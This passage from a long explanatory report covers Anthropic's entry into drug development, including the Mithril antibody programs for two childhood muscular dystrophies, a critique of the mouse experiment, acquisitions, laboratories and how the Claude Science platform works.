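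An employee of XtalPi, a Chinese company that uses AI in drug discovery, gave Yicai a more ordinary commercial explanation. The employee said that coding has become an important source of income for AI companies, and that the leading ones now need another field where their models can make money.

### Could a supplier become a rival?

A drugmaker that buys Claude helps fund a company that now develops drugs. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warned that Anthropic might become a competitive threat, but said partnerships were more likely because large drugmakers have decades of research data that technology companies lack.

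Anthropic's main reply is that it has chosen diseases its customers don't want. But it could choose differently later. According to TipRanks' *Anthropic’s Claude Enters Pharma Labs as AI Push Speeds Up Drug Work*, the company presented itself in October 2025 as helping scientists, in contrast to Isomorphic Labs, which was developing its own drugs. Eight months later Anthropic announced its own drug programs, but did not promise to work only on neglected diseases. ASCO AI in Oncology describes them as an "initial focus", and CTech reports that Anthropic would focus on them "in part".

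Anthropic could also use the laboratory, staff and methods it assembles for a rare muscle disease to develop more profitable drugs. If its first programs go well, moving into its customers' markets will become easier and more tempting.

Customers also have reason to worry about their data. Ramy Farid, who runs the drug-design software company Schrödinger, told pharmaphorum that "everybody has access to the actual AI itself", and most of the people interviewed for the article thought the real advantage was data. A drugmaker using Claude may give it unpublished targets, toxicity results or trial plans. Bristol Myers Squibb, for example, has used Claude to analyse proprietary data and estimate a trial's chance of success, according to 龙. Records of failed experiments would also be valuable to a competitor, because they show which approaches to avoid.

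Claude Science leaves data sets within the laboratory's own infrastructure, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. This limits how much data leaves the laboratory, but Claude still has to receive whatever it is asked to read. On its product page *발견에서 실제 적용까지*, Anthropic assures customers that they can handle "clinical trial data and proprietary compounds with confidence". This is a marketing statement and does not set out any legal limits.

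Anthropic's standard commercial terms in 2025 barred it from training models on business customers' content and allowed it to use their confidential information only for the purposes of the agreement. Individual subscribers had weaker protection, because from autumn 2025 Anthropic could train on their conversations unless they opted out. Claude Science is available on individual plans, so a scientist who uses a personal account for company work could expose data that the employer's contract would have protected.

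Anthropic's scientists work closely with the six research partners, partly to learn where drug development goes wrong. Even under a strict ban on training, they would remember what they had seen when they returned to the company's own programs. Using separate staff for the partnerships and the in-house programs would address this more directly, but it would also block some of the learning that Kauderer-Abrams wants.

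Working on neglected diseases reduces the problem, because customers have little data on diseases they aren't studying. Some of the problem remains because what a customer knows about making a stable antibody, or about why a certain kind of molecule damages the liver, can be useful for many diseases.

### How drugmakers responded

Large drugmakers continued to partner with Anthropic after the June announcement. Eleven weeks later, on 16 September 2026, Novo Nordisk announced a collaboration with the company to speed up drug discovery and development. Jensen (2026) reports in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* that the first project will test Claude Science on selected research tasks. Novo also plans to use Anthropic's models to write software. Its chief executive, Mike Doustdar, said the partnership would "supercharge our R&D organization".

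Bristol Myers Squibb was the last of the six research partners to join and plans to expand the work in 2027, according to 龙. Anthropic's drug programs do not seem to have deterred either company.

The Novo Nordisk deal is still a fairly easy test. The two companies already had a partnership by the time Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, according to BioSpace's *Novartis CEO joins Anthropic board, embedding AI in the heart of biopharma*. Novo Nordisk disclosed no financial terms, so the new deal may be small. The company makes most of its money from diabetes and obesity drugs, which a muscular dystrophy program does not threaten. It also announced the deal two days before Reuters revealed Anthropic's wet lab and six weeks before the Mithril purchase became public.

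A new contract with a company that sells muscular dystrophy drugs would be better evidence, as would a larger renewal by a customer that now knows about the lab and the purchase. Companies that decide against Claude have little reason to announce it, so the public record probably understates customers' concern.

Narasimhan, who heads Novartis and is a director of Anthropic, can ask about the drug programs and object if they come too close to Novartis's work. Anthropic's other drugmaker customers have no seat on the board, and might wonder how much a competitor's chief executive learns there about Anthropic's plans.

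The XtalPi employee responded to Anthropic's October announcement by saying that a major new player had made competition fiercer. XtalPi sells AI drug discovery to the same drugmakers, so it has more to fear from Anthropic than most of them do. The employee also argued that companies such as Anthropic will have to work with specialists, which would benefit XtalPi, because these companies lack high-quality private data and can't realistically build a complete laboratory system.

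### What Isomorphic Labs and OpenAI chose

An AI company can enter drug research without choosing neglected diseases. Isomorphic Labs has concentrated its own programs on cancer and immune diseases, two of the industry's most competitive fields. Competing with drugmakers has not stopped the company from working with them. It designs drugs with Eli Lilly and Novartis under agreements signed in January 2024, and Novartis expanded its agreement a year later.

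Isomorphic, however, works closely with a few partners on particular targets, so a contract can specify who may pursue which one. Anthropic sells general-purpose software to nearly all the large drugmakers. It could hardly negotiate a list of diseases to avoid with each of them, and the combined list would cover most of the profitable ones. Working only on diseases that none of them wants to pursue is much simpler.

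ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, instead spun off its drug research into a company called Anew Labs, which raised about $290 million at a valuation of about $1.5 billion, according to a report relayed by Yicai. Yicai presents this as a way to get outside money for slow and uncertain work. Separate ownership could also make it easier to keep customers' data away from the people developing drugs.

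OpenAI has concentrated on tools. On 20 October 2026 it announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) describes the company as a startup building AI agents to help drug companies manage development. OpenAI is combining it with Rosalind, its models and tools for life sciences research. According to Yicai, Orchestra's agents can track experiments and work out how a manufacturing delay would affect a clinical trial. The purchase did not give OpenAI a drug program, so it did not require OpenAI to choose a disease.

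OpenAI and Anthropic wanted much the same knowledge. Drug development takes a lot of coordination between laboratories, manufacturers and trial sites, and both companies want AI to do more of it. OpenAI bought a company that makes software for this coordination, while Anthropic bought one whose founder was already using Claude to do it. OpenAI can learn from Orchestra's users without owning a drug, but only from what they are willing to share.

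## The first two target diseases and how the treatment is meant to work

In the June demonstration that The Decoder reported, Claude took less than an hour to pick 32 of 100 rare genetic diseases for computational screening, in which software predicts whether a molecule might act on a target. In that time, Claude could sort diseases by facts already in databases, such as whether researchers know the faulty gene and the shape of its protein, but finding out whether a treatment would help patients takes experiments. A list of 32 diseases is also too long to settle the choice of two drug programs, although it could save scientists some reading.

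There is no known link between this demonstration and the diseases Anthropic named in October. Mithril's founder was already interested in those diseases. *Dancing with the DGC* (Tranbarger, 2025), which came out sixteen months before the June demonstration, discussed the group of proteins that anchors muscle cells and is central to both diseases. Anthropic might have run a similar review before buying Mithril in July, but there is no evidence that it did.

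Both programs are for rare genetic diseases, and Anthropic does not appear to have since named a tropical disease for a program of its own. The closest it has come is an experiment with scorpion venom, which kills mostly children in hot, poor regions. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes how an internal research model designed small proteins to attach to the venom's nerve toxins. Claude worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, which Anthropic wrote with Citrini Research, a financial research firm. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then tested 211 designs for binding. A protein that attaches to a toxin could be a first step towards an antivenom, but Anthropic presented the work as a test of Claude's usefulness in drug discovery. DoNews reports that Tranbarger is preparing more rare-disease projects, so Anthropic's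 next programs will probably be for rare diseases too.

### LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy

The more advanced program is for LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy, which is present from birth. Children develop it when both their copies of the LAMA2 gene are faulty, usually because each parent, though healthy, carries one faulty copy. The gene contains the instructions for laminin-α2, one of three protein chains that make up laminin-211. This large protein lies just outside muscle fibres and helps hold them in place.

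Children who make no laminin-α2 have the severe form. Symptoms begin in the first six months of life, according to *Dual AAV gene therapy using laminin-linking proteins ameliorates muscle and nerve defects*. *Dual transgene amelioration of Lama2-null muscular dystrophy* reports that these babies are floppy, never learn to walk, and often die of muscle wasting and respiratory failure by their second decade. Some die before they are ten. Children who make some working laminin-α2 tend to fall ill later, and many can walk. Laminin-α2 also supports the cells that insulate nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, so the disease can damage nerves as well as muscles.

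Estimates of its frequency vary widely. *Spatial proteomics reveals recombinant human laminin-111 restores adhesion signaling to laminin-α2–deficient muscle* gives a range of 1.36 to 20 cases per million people, or about 460 to 6,800 patients in the United States. *Human laminin-111 and laminin-211 protein therapy prevents muscle disease progression* instead gives an incidence, the rate of new cases, of 10 to 90 per million. Many patients die young, so counts of living patients are lower.

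The uncertainty about prevalence affects whether treating the disease would be unprofitable. In the earlier example, a drug for a disease with five patients per million broke even at about $200,000 per patient per year. On the same rough assumptions, a LAMA2 drug would break even at about $735,000 if prevalence is at the low end of the range and only $50,000 if it is at the high end. American insurers already pay prices like these for other rare diseases. But the example assumes an average chance of success, and investors may well expect a lower one for a disease that no drug has yet treated.

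For now, doctors can only treat the symptoms. They use physiotherapy and braces for joints that are becoming stiff, feeding tubes, machines to support breathing, and sometimes surgery for a curved spine.

### Alpha-dystroglycanopathy

Anthropic's other program targets alpha-dystroglycanopathy, a group of diseases in which alpha-dystroglycan, a protein on the surface of muscle fibres, lacks a properly built chain of sugars. Faults in any of about 18 genes can cause these diseases. Most of these genes carry the instructions for enzymes that build the sugar chain or supply its ingredients.

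The effects range from fatal to fairly mild. Babies with Walker-Warburg syndrome, the most severe form, have malformed brains and eyes and usually die within a few years. Milder forms include some limb-girdle muscular dystrophies, which weaken the hips and shoulders and may not begin until adulthood. Frequency varies by form and country. Fukuyama muscular dystrophy is very rare in most of the world but is one of the most common childhood muscular dystrophies in Japan, where many patients have inherited the same ancient mutation.

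Until recently, care for every form treated only symptoms. That changed less than four weeks after Anthropic announced its program, when the FDA approved BridgeBio's Welgemda (BBP-418) for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy type 2I/R9. People with this form have a fault in FKRP, one of the enzymes that build the sugar chain. Welgemda supplies extra ribitol, a raw material for the chain, so that a partly working enzyme can build more of it. *FDA Approves BBP-418 as First Treatment* (Ciccone, 2026) reports that the drug improved walking, breathing and the sugar chain itself in the phase 3 trial.

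Welgemda costs nearly $1 million a year, and Wall Street analysts expect it to become a blockbuster, according to *FDA approves BridgeBio muscular dystrophy drug* (Gardner, 2026). Drug companies usually call a drug a blockbuster when its sales exceed $1 billion a year. At this price, that would take a little over a thousand patients, or more after discounts.

Alpha-dystroglycanopathy as a whole is hard to call neglected, because at least one form has attracted a company that now expects large sales. Patients with the other forms still have no drug like Welgemda, and the children with the most severe forms are the hardest to treat. Anthropic says its programs are for childhood dystrophies, so it may be aiming mainly at these other forms. But a treatment that worked in every form would compete with Welgemda for some patients.

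### What anchors a muscle fibre

A muscle fibre is a single long cell that shortens and lengthens many thousands of times a day. A thin sheet of proteins called the basement membrane surrounds it and spreads the strain. A chain of molecules connects the two, and from the inside outwards it works like this:

1. Inside the fibre, a protein called dystrophin attaches the cell's internal skeleton to beta-dystroglycan. (Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack working dystrophin.)
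2. Beta-dystroglycan passes through the cell's outer membrane and attaches to alpha-dystroglycan on the outer surface.
3. Alpha-dystroglycan carries a long sugar chain called matriglycan, which the enzyme LARGE1 builds.
4. One end of laminin-211 attaches to the matriglycan.
5. The other ends of laminin-211 join with neighbouring laminin molecules to form a mesh. The mesh connects to nidogen and collagen IV, the other main proteins of the basement membrane.

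Laminin-211 also attaches to the fibre through another surface protein, α7β1 integrin. *Laminin and Integrin in LAMA2-Related Congenital Muscular Dystrophy*, a review by Barraza-Flores, Bates and colleagues (2020), explains that this attachment is also impaired in LAMA2 disease.

If one link in the chain fails, each contraction pulls on a poorly supported membrane. The membrane tears and the fibre dies. Muscle can replace lost fibres for a time, but repeated damage causes lasting inflammation, and scar tissue gradually replaces the muscle.

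*Linker Protein Repair of LAMA2 Dystrophic Neuromuscular Basement Membranes* (Yurchenco and McKee, 2019) describes two forms of the laminin defect in LAMA2 disease. In one mild form, patients make a laminin-211 that can attach to the fibre but cannot join the mesh. In the severe form, laminin-211 is missing and a related protein, laminin-411, takes its place, but it cannot form a mesh and barely attaches to alpha-dystroglycan.

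In alpha-dystroglycanopathy, the laminin is normal, but the matriglycan is missing or too short, so the laminin has little to attach to. Muscular Dystrophy News' *Large1 Gene Helps MD Mice Live Longer by Restoring Muscle Function* explains that alpha-dystroglycan cannot act as an anchor without these sugars.

| Part of the anchor | Severe LAMA2 disease | One mild type of LAMA2 disease | Alpha-dystroglycanopathy |
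|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-dystroglycan | Present | Present | Present |
| Matriglycan on alpha-dystroglycan | Present | Present | Missing or too short |
| Laminin-211 | Missing | Present, but cannot join the mesh | Present |
| Nidogen and collagen IV | Present | Present | Present |

Beta-dystroglycan, nidogen and collagen IV are present in every column. A treatment could therefore connect two parts on either side of the broken link without repairing it.

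### A bispecific antibody as a bridge

An ordinary antibody is a Y-shaped protein whose two arms attach to the same kind of molecule. In a bispecific antibody, engineers give each arm a different target. Mithril's antibody attaches to the muscle fibre at one end and to the surrounding tissue at the other, partly replacing the missing connection, according to WATTBA's *Anthropic koopt biotechbedrijf van één persoon* (2026).

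In alpha-dystroglycanopathy, one arm of the treatment can attach to beta-dystroglycan and the other to laminin-211, bypassing alpha-dystroglycan and its missing sugars. It then matters much less which of the 18 or so genes is faulty, so the treatment could in principle help the whole group. A drug that corrects one enzyme helps only patients with a fault in that enzyme.

Researchers had already tested this design before Tranbarger founded Mithril. They built a bispecific antibody against beta-dystroglycan and laminin-211 and gave it to mice with a faulty LARGE1 gene. The treated mice had better muscle function and less muscle damage from exercise. Mithril's approach to alpha-dystroglycanopathy therefore has some independent support, but the basic idea did not come from Mithril or Claude.

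Severe LAMA2 disease needs a different solution, because these patients have no laminin-211 for the antibody to attach to. WATTBA and DoNews do not name the molecules at either end of Mithril's antibody, but there are a few plausible choices for the outer one. Laminin-411 and laminin-211 share two of their three chains, so an antibody against a shared chain might work in both diseases. But laminin-411 does not form a mesh, so the fibre would be attached to something poorly secured. An antibody that attached to nidogen or collagen IV would avoid this problem.

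Either way, the bridge has to withstand being pulled from both ends whenever the muscle contracts, whereas most antibodies only need to stay attached to their target. Single bonds between an antibody and its target break and re-form, so the treatment would depend on many bridges sharing the load. The antibody would also have to leave the bloodstream and reach muscles throughout the body, especially the diaphragm, because respiratory failure kills many of these patients.

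Too high a dose can make this kind of drug less effective. If nearly every site on the fibre and in the basement membrane has a separate antibody attached, the free arms have nowhere to attach, and few bridges form. Researchers have to find a dose between too little and too much, and it may differ between a mouse and a child.

Even an effective bridging antibody would leave some of the disease untreated. Laminin-211 anchors the muscle cell and also sends signals into it, and the antibody might restore only the anchoring. It also would not directly repair the cell's attachment through integrin. Antibodies barely enter the brain, and the brain and eye malformations of severe alpha-dystroglycanopathy develop before birth.

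### Earlier ways of repairing the same anchor

Scientists have worked on LAMA2 disease for decades, and several of their treatments have helped mice. The most direct approach is to supply laminin as a drug. Much of this research has used laminin-111, which is found in embryonic muscle and closely resembles laminin-211. *Spatial proteomics* recounts earlier experiments in which mouse laminin-111 slowed the disease in mice and strengthened their muscles. *Human laminin-111 and laminin-211 protein therapy* then tested human laminins in mice with weakened immune systems, which are less likely to reject a human protein. Both human laminins prevented the muscle disease from progressing.

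But laminin is difficult to manufacture because it consists of three intertwined chains and is at least five times as large as an antibody. A bispecific antibody would be easier to produce, since drug companies have made antibodies in bulk for decades.

Gene therapy would have the patient's own cells make the missing protein. The usual carrier is adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus whose own genes researchers replace with a therapeutic one. It has room for about 4,700 letters of DNA, but the instructions for laminin-α2 take up more than 9,000. The closely related gene for laminin-α1 is also too large, and *LAMA2 Congenital Muscle Dystrophy* gives this as the reason researchers turned to small linker proteins.

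Linker proteins are the approach most similar to Mithril's antibody, because they too connect parts of the anchor that remain. Yurchenco and McKee describe two: αLNNd, which enables a defective laminin to join the mesh, and a shortened form of the natural protein agrin, which attaches laminin to alpha-dystroglycan. Patients with the mild mesh fault would need only αLNNd, while patients with severe disease would need both, because laminin-411 fails to join the mesh or attach to alpha-dystroglycan. *Dual transgene amelioration* tested the pair in mice that had no laminin-α2 and were bred to make both linkers in their muscles. The mice lived longer and were stronger, but the muscle linkers did not repair their nerves.

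This gives some reason for caution about the antibody. A single antibody can form only one bridge, but severe LAMA2 disease breaks the anchor in two places. An antibody that attached to collagen IV or nidogen might bypass both breaks, but one that attached to laminin-411 would leave the mesh unrepaired.

A team led by Markus Rüegg at the University of Basel has developed the linkers furthest. It is working on a gene therapy with a spin-off company, SEAL Therapeutics, and has extended the treatment from muscles to nerves. In Technology Networks' *Gene therapy shows promise for fatal childhood muscle disease*, Rüegg says that mice treated immediately after birth "develop quite normally just like their healthy peers". The treated mice also live long lives. This is a better result than anyone has reported for Mithril's antibody, but babies would rarely be treated so early unless hospitals screened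 newborns for the disease.

To treat alpha-dystroglycanopathy in mice that lacked the Large1 gene, researchers at the University of Iowa gave them a working copy. Although the researchers waited until the disease was advanced, the mice regained muscle function and lived longer, according to Muscular Dystrophy News. That is encouraging for patients who already have severe symptoms, but few patients have a fault in this gene.

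An antibody might be worth developing even if gene therapy works better in mice. AAV gene therapy can normally be given only once, because the immune system learns to attack the virus and blocks a second dose. The effect may fade as a child's muscles grow. The high doses needed to reach muscles throughout the body can also be dangerous. In 2025, two boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving the gene therapy Elevidys. Doctors can lower the dose of an antibody or stop giving it, but the patient would probably need infusions for life.

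### The mouse experiment

Mithril has tested its LAMA2 antibody in mice with the disease. WATTBA reports that seven mice received the antibody and four received a sham solution. At six weeks old, the treated mice had about twice the grip strength and front-leg muscle strength of the others. DoNews reports a similar doubling in the mice on the highest dose, so Mithril must have tried more than one dose. It also reports that four of eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one mouse in the highest-dose group.

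DoNews and WATTBA seem to give different numbers of mice, but their accounts agree if the highest-dose group also began with eight. Seven treated and four untreated mice would then have survived, as WATTBA reports. This is an inference, since DoNews does not give the size of the treated group. Neither account gives the doses or the age at which treatment began.

If only survivors took the strength tests, the doubling may understate the benefit. The untreated mice that died were probably among the weakest, so the four that remained would have been stronger than the group as a whole. But twice the strength of a very sick mouse could still be far below normal, and neither account compares the treated mice with healthy ones.

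The difference in deaths is weak evidence by itself. Assuming eight mice in each group, five of the sixteen died, and a statistician would ask how often chance alone would divide five deaths this unevenly. Fisher's exact test answers this by counting every way in which the deaths could fall:

- There are 4,368 ways to choose which five of the sixteen mice die.
- In 1,232 of them, at least four of the five deaths fall in the same group, whichever group that is.
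- 1,232 divided by 4,368 is about 0.28.

If the antibody had no effect on survival and the researchers had assigned the mice at random, a split at least this uneven would still turn up about 28% of the time. This figure is the two-sided p-value, and scientists commonly ask for less than 5%. It is not the probability that the antibody is useless. The experiment was too small to tell whether the antibody prolongs life. With sixteen mice in each group and the same death rates (eight deaths against two), the p-value would fall to about 5%.

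The strength results may be less likely to be due to chance. If all seven treated mice were stronger than all four untreated ones, random assignment alone would produce that split only once in 330 times. But the press accounts give averages, so the groups may have overlapped.

A larger worry is that the groups differed in other ways. WATTBA reports that the researchers assigned mice by litter instead of at random. Mice from one litter share a mother, a cage and much of their early feeding, so they tend to resemble each other. If the four untreated mice came from a single litter of small, underfed pups, they would have been weak regardless of treatment. Assigning mice by litter also reduces the independent evidence, because seven mice from two litters are closer to two observations than to seven.

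The researchers also tested the treated mice 126 to 161 days later than the untreated ones, and the colony moved in between. Both groups were six weeks old when tested, but a move can change the food, noise, cage microbes and handlers. Handling matters for grip tests, in which a person pulls a mouse backwards by the tail until it lets go of a bar. A tester who pulls a little faster, or encourages the treated mice to hold on, can unintentionally change the score.

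The result is still plausible. Doubled strength is a large effect, and the earlier antibody and linker experiments give good biological reasons to expect some benefit. But the experiment's design makes it impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the drug. Mithril's team disclosed these weaknesses and plans to repeat the experiment, running both groups at the same time and using researchers who do not know which mice received the antibody. Splitting each litter between the two groups would remove the other main source of doubt.

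## Who does the work: staff, acquired companies and laboratories

Mithril's programs now belong to Anthropic's life sciences team, which barely existed in the summer of 2025. Around that time, Eric Kauderer-Abrams left the diagnostics startup he was running to lead the team. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reports that by May 2026, when he spoke at a synthetic biology conference in San Jose, Anthropic was hiring biologists and had opened wet labs for basic research. Anthropic aims to make life sciences research and development ten times as fast.

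The size of the team is unclear. According to Geo News' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026), Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters in September that life sciences was already one of Anthropic's biggest areas of investment by headcount and resources. The company was advertising for someone to expand its purchasing and for a specialist in measuring the properties of proteins and nucleic acids, roles that a company selling only software would have little use for.

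Kauderer-Abrams said in May that his staff mainly train Claude to match or exceed human experts across biology. Some of the team's scientists also work with the six partner organisations. Jonah Cool, who leads the partnerships, is a cell biologist and geneticist by training, according to Fortune (2026). Cody Tranbarger, Mithril's founder, runs both muscular dystrophy programs, but it is unclear how many colleagues work on them with him.

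### Coefficient Bio

In April, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a New York startup that was about eight months old, for a reported $400 million. Anthropic later confirmed the purchase to Reuters but would not comment on the price.

Coefficient Bio's four founders knew both the software and the business of drug development. Nathan Frey and Samuel Stanton had worked on machine learning at Prescient Design, an AI unit of the drugmaker Genentech, according to pharmaphorum's *AI giant Anthropic buys Coefficient Bio for $400m*. Aris Theologis, the chief executive, had been chief business officer at the protein-design company Evozyne. He had expanded its partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*. Joyce Hong had spent nearly five years at Roivant Sciences, which builds companies around drugs that other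 firms have set aside.

Anthropic paid $400 million for Coefficient. Reports of the startup's headcount range from six to nine, so the price was between $44 million and $67 million per person. The venture capital firm Dimension held about half of Coefficient and reported a return of 38,513%, according to The Decoder. That return on a stake worth about $200 million implies that Dimension had invested only about $520,000. Unless other investors contributed far more, Coefficient could not have built much of a laboratory or taken a drug very far in development, so Anthropic was mostly paying for the team.

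Muppidi and Palazzolo reported that Coefficient's planning software was also meant to manage regulatory strategy. Coefficient's staff joined the part of Anthropic that makes tools for the biotech industry. They knew how to choose targets, pick the kind of treatment (such as a pill, an antibody or a gene therapy) and decide which programs to fund. Anthropic needs those skills for its own drugs too, but there is no evidence that Coefficient's team chose Mithril or works on its antibodies.

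### Mithril Medicine and its founder

Tranbarger came to drug development through finance. He studied biology and economics at Amherst College, worked on biotech fundraising and mergers at Goldman Sachs, and then became an investor at Casdin Capital, according to DoNews. In 2019, while looking into Harvard Business School, he read about Rich Horgan, a graduate whose brother had Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Horgan had founded the charity Cure Rare Disease to develop treatments for conditions too rare to attract drug companies. Some months later Tranbarger wrote to him on LinkedIn to offer help, and eventually joined the charity's board.

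He then worked at the gene-editing company Prime Medicine. In 2023 he began a joint degree in biotechnology and business at Harvard, and he also helped start Revision Bio. He founded Mithril in 2025 with help and seed money from Atlas Venture. His interest in diseases with very few patients therefore began several years before Anthropic's drug plans.

Mithril took its LAMA2 treatment from idea to first mouse results in under 18 months. Tranbarger built on the earlier bispecific antibody for alpha-dystroglycanopathy from a team at the drugmaker Sanofi. He still had to adapt the idea to LAMA2 disease, find laboratories to make and test the antibody, and persuade investors to pay for it.

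Anthropic did not say what it paid. The July date for the purchase comes only from DoNews and is unconfirmed. If it is right, the two companies were probably already talking on 30 June, when Kauderer-Abrams announced the drug programs, because even a small acquisition usually takes weeks to negotiate. In that case, Anthropic may have had a good idea of which diseases it would work on first when it did not answer The Verge's question about them.

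### How Tranbarger, Claude and the laboratories divided the work

Tranbarger calls his way of working "Pipeline-in-a-Person", where a pipeline is a company's set of drug programs. He chose the direction of the research, made the plans, judged the results and managed relations between the organisations involved, and he could consult part-time scientific advisers. Claude handled contracts, schedules, emails and handovers between projects, organised data and helped plan experiments. The 11 outside laboratories did the physical work.

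A round of testing might go like this:

1. Tranbarger decides to find out whether a higher dose makes the mice stronger.
2. Claude drafts a study plan, calculates how much antibody the mice will need and writes to laboratories for prices.
3. Tranbarger corrects the plan, picks the laboratories and signs the contracts.
4. One laboratory makes the antibody in cultured cells, and another checks that it is pure and still attaches to both its targets.
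5. A third laboratory gives the antibody to the mice and measures their grip.
6. Claude collects the results, points out anything missing and drafts a summary. Tranbarger decides what to try next.

Claude's steps are mostly administrative, but mistakes in them can ruin an experiment. Half of the untreated mice in Mithril's study died before it ended. If an antibody for animals that sick arrives three weeks late, some of them may already be dead and the rest too old for the planned test. A small company would normally employ a project manager to prevent such delays.

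How much Claude contributed to the science is less clear. Helping to plan an experiment could mean filling in a standard template or proposing the doses and measurements. Most of the available information about the division of work comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and from Tranbarger, who now works there. A record of how often he had to correct Claude's plans would be more informative than a list of the tasks Claude did.

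### Contract laboratories and Anthropic's own wet lab

A contract laboratory runs experiments for customers, who agree on a procedure and a price, send the material and get data back weeks or months later. The laboratory already has the mouse rooms, trained staff and permits, and spreads their cost over many customers. For a company with one employee, hiring one is the only practical way to test a drug in animals. But the customer may have to wait for a slot and, because they aren't in the room, may never hear that the mice seemed agitated on the day of the test.

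Anthropic uses outside laboratories as well as its own. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that this was typical of biotech companies and there were some things "we can do much faster in our own hands". The company still sends out work that others can do efficiently. Two outside laboratories tested the set of Claude-designed protein binders that it published in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

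Anthropic formed its own research group in spring 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which quotes the company's account of its Bay Area lab. The lab operates at biosafety levels 1 and 2, the two lowest of four, and does not handle germs that can infect people. Its first announced result, in September, was a system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. A biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years.

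Human scientists do all the physical work in the lab, but Anthropic hopes to automate more of it. In August the company released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a protocol that lets Claude control laboratory equipment. DoNews reports that Genentech researchers used it to link an automatic pipette, a robot arm and a measuring instrument, and to measure protein concentrations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026) says the Bay Area lab is likely to use the protocol too. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that automating laboratory work with AI was still "in the very early innings".

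He also called real laboratory work "the final test" in biology and expects it to remain so for a while. A computer can check a mathematical proof or run code to see whether it works, but in biology, he said at the May conference, often "there is no single unambiguous source of truth" to train a model on. Software can estimate whether an antibody will attach to beta-dystroglycan, for example. Researchers still have to test the antibody in an animal, because software cannot yet reliably predict whether enough of it will reach a child's diaphragm and stay attached through thousands of breaths a day.

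There is no evidence that the wet lab has done any work for the muscular dystrophy programs. A spokesperson told Reuters that the lab was not specifically for drug discovery and declined to elaborate. Mithril ran its experiments at outside laboratories and was an independent company for most of that time.

The lab's staff could still help from now on by measuring how tightly each new version of an antibody attaches to its targets. Getting results in days instead of weeks would let Tranbarger try more versions. Mouse experiments and the formal safety studies that the FDA requires will probably stay with contract laboratories, because an animal facility is expensive to run for two programs.

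### What the one-person model saves

Mithril had one full-time employee, but many more people worked on its drugs. If each of the 11 laboratories gave it half of one person's time, that would add the equivalent of five or six full-time people, not counting the advisers. Small drug companies that investors call virtual biotechs worked in much the same way before Claude existed, with a handful of employees directing experiments that contractors carried out. The fair comparison for Mithril is therefore a virtual biotech of perhaps five people, which would also rely on outside laboratories.

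| Cost | What happens to it in a one-person company |
|---|---|
| Project management and office work | Mostly disappears |
| Laboratory scientists | Moves to contractors |
| Laboratory space and equipment | Moves to contractors, who share it among customers |
| Specialist advice | Moves to part-time advisers |
| Mice, chemicals and antibody production | Stays about the same |

A virtual biotech already contracts out its laboratory work, so Claude mainly adds the saving in the first row. Suppose Mithril would otherwise have needed four more employees, each costing $300,000 a year including benefits and office space. It would save $4.2 million over the roughly three and a half years between its founding and the earliest possible human trial, or $2.1 million for each of its two programs. Based on figures from Sertkaya and colleagues, direct preclinical spending on a successful drug is about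 $12 million, so the saving per program would be around 18% of that.

Preclinical work is about 40% of a drug's full cost, so if every program saved the same 18% on that work, the full cost would fall by about 7%. In the earlier example, the break-even point would move from five patients per million to about 4.6. The staffing numbers are invented, but even doubling the saving would make few additional diseases profitable for commercial companies. The saving would matter more to a charity or a founder with a small seed investment, because having to hire four people first might prevent them from starting at all.

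The model could save more by saving time. Getting a first mouse result in under 18 months is fast, but the first human trial would still come more than three years after the company began. Insilico Medicine, with a much larger staff, took about two and a half years to go from choosing a target to a first human trial of rentosertib, its drug for lung scarring.

A very small staff may also miss more mistakes. An in-house statistician or animal scientist might have objected to the design of Mithril's mouse experiment, although a shortage of mice or money could also explain the design. The delay from repeating the experiment could cost more than that specialist's salary. Mithril also depended on one person's health and judgement, a risk that investors usually try to avoid.

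Mithril's success shows that one capable person, with Claude, advisers, investors and enough contractors, can get a promising idea as far as testing in mice. It doesn't show how often this would work. Anthropic would still have bought Mithril if forty-nine other founders had tried the same thing and failed, and few people would have heard of them. We also can't tell how much of the speed came from Claude and how much from Tranbarger's experience or the earlier research, because there is no comparison company that did the same work without Claude.

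The scorpion-venom experiment used Claude in a similar way, though for a much shorter task. *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026) describes how Claude ran more than 300 agents on more than 300 graphics processors overnight, then sent the finished designs to a laboratory. Citrini's analysts had never developed drugs, so this is some evidence that Claude can replace specialist skill in design. But they had Anthropic's help and a model that other customers could not buy, and they stopped long before animal tests.

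Tranbarger's new programs will be a harder test of his method, especially if he picks a disease for which nobody has tried a similar antibody. But he will run them inside a company with its own biologists, lawyers and laboratory, so even repeated successes would not show how much one person could do alone.

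## What Claude contributes to drug discovery, stage by stage

Claude's work for Mithril was mostly administrative, so the muscular dystrophy programs provide little evidence of how well it does science. Better evidence comes from a protein design experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 and the work with six outside organisations that it described in October.

### A session in Claude Science

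A scientist using Claude Science types a request in ordinary language. A single request, such as one to screen for a promising drug compound, can start a whole analysis, according to MedCity News. A coordinating agent, which is a Claude model, drafts a plan and hands parts of the work to other agents. It prompts the scientist for approval before using a new computer or other resource, and the scientist can change or revoke any decision, according to Anthropic.

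The agents then look up existing knowledge in more than 60 databases, including UniProt for proteins, ClinVar for genetic variants and ChEMBL for compounds with biological effects. Claude relies on specialist models for some calculations. Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 predict how proteins fold and how other molecules bind to them, while Evo 2 analyses DNA. These models run on the laboratory's own computers or on rented ones.

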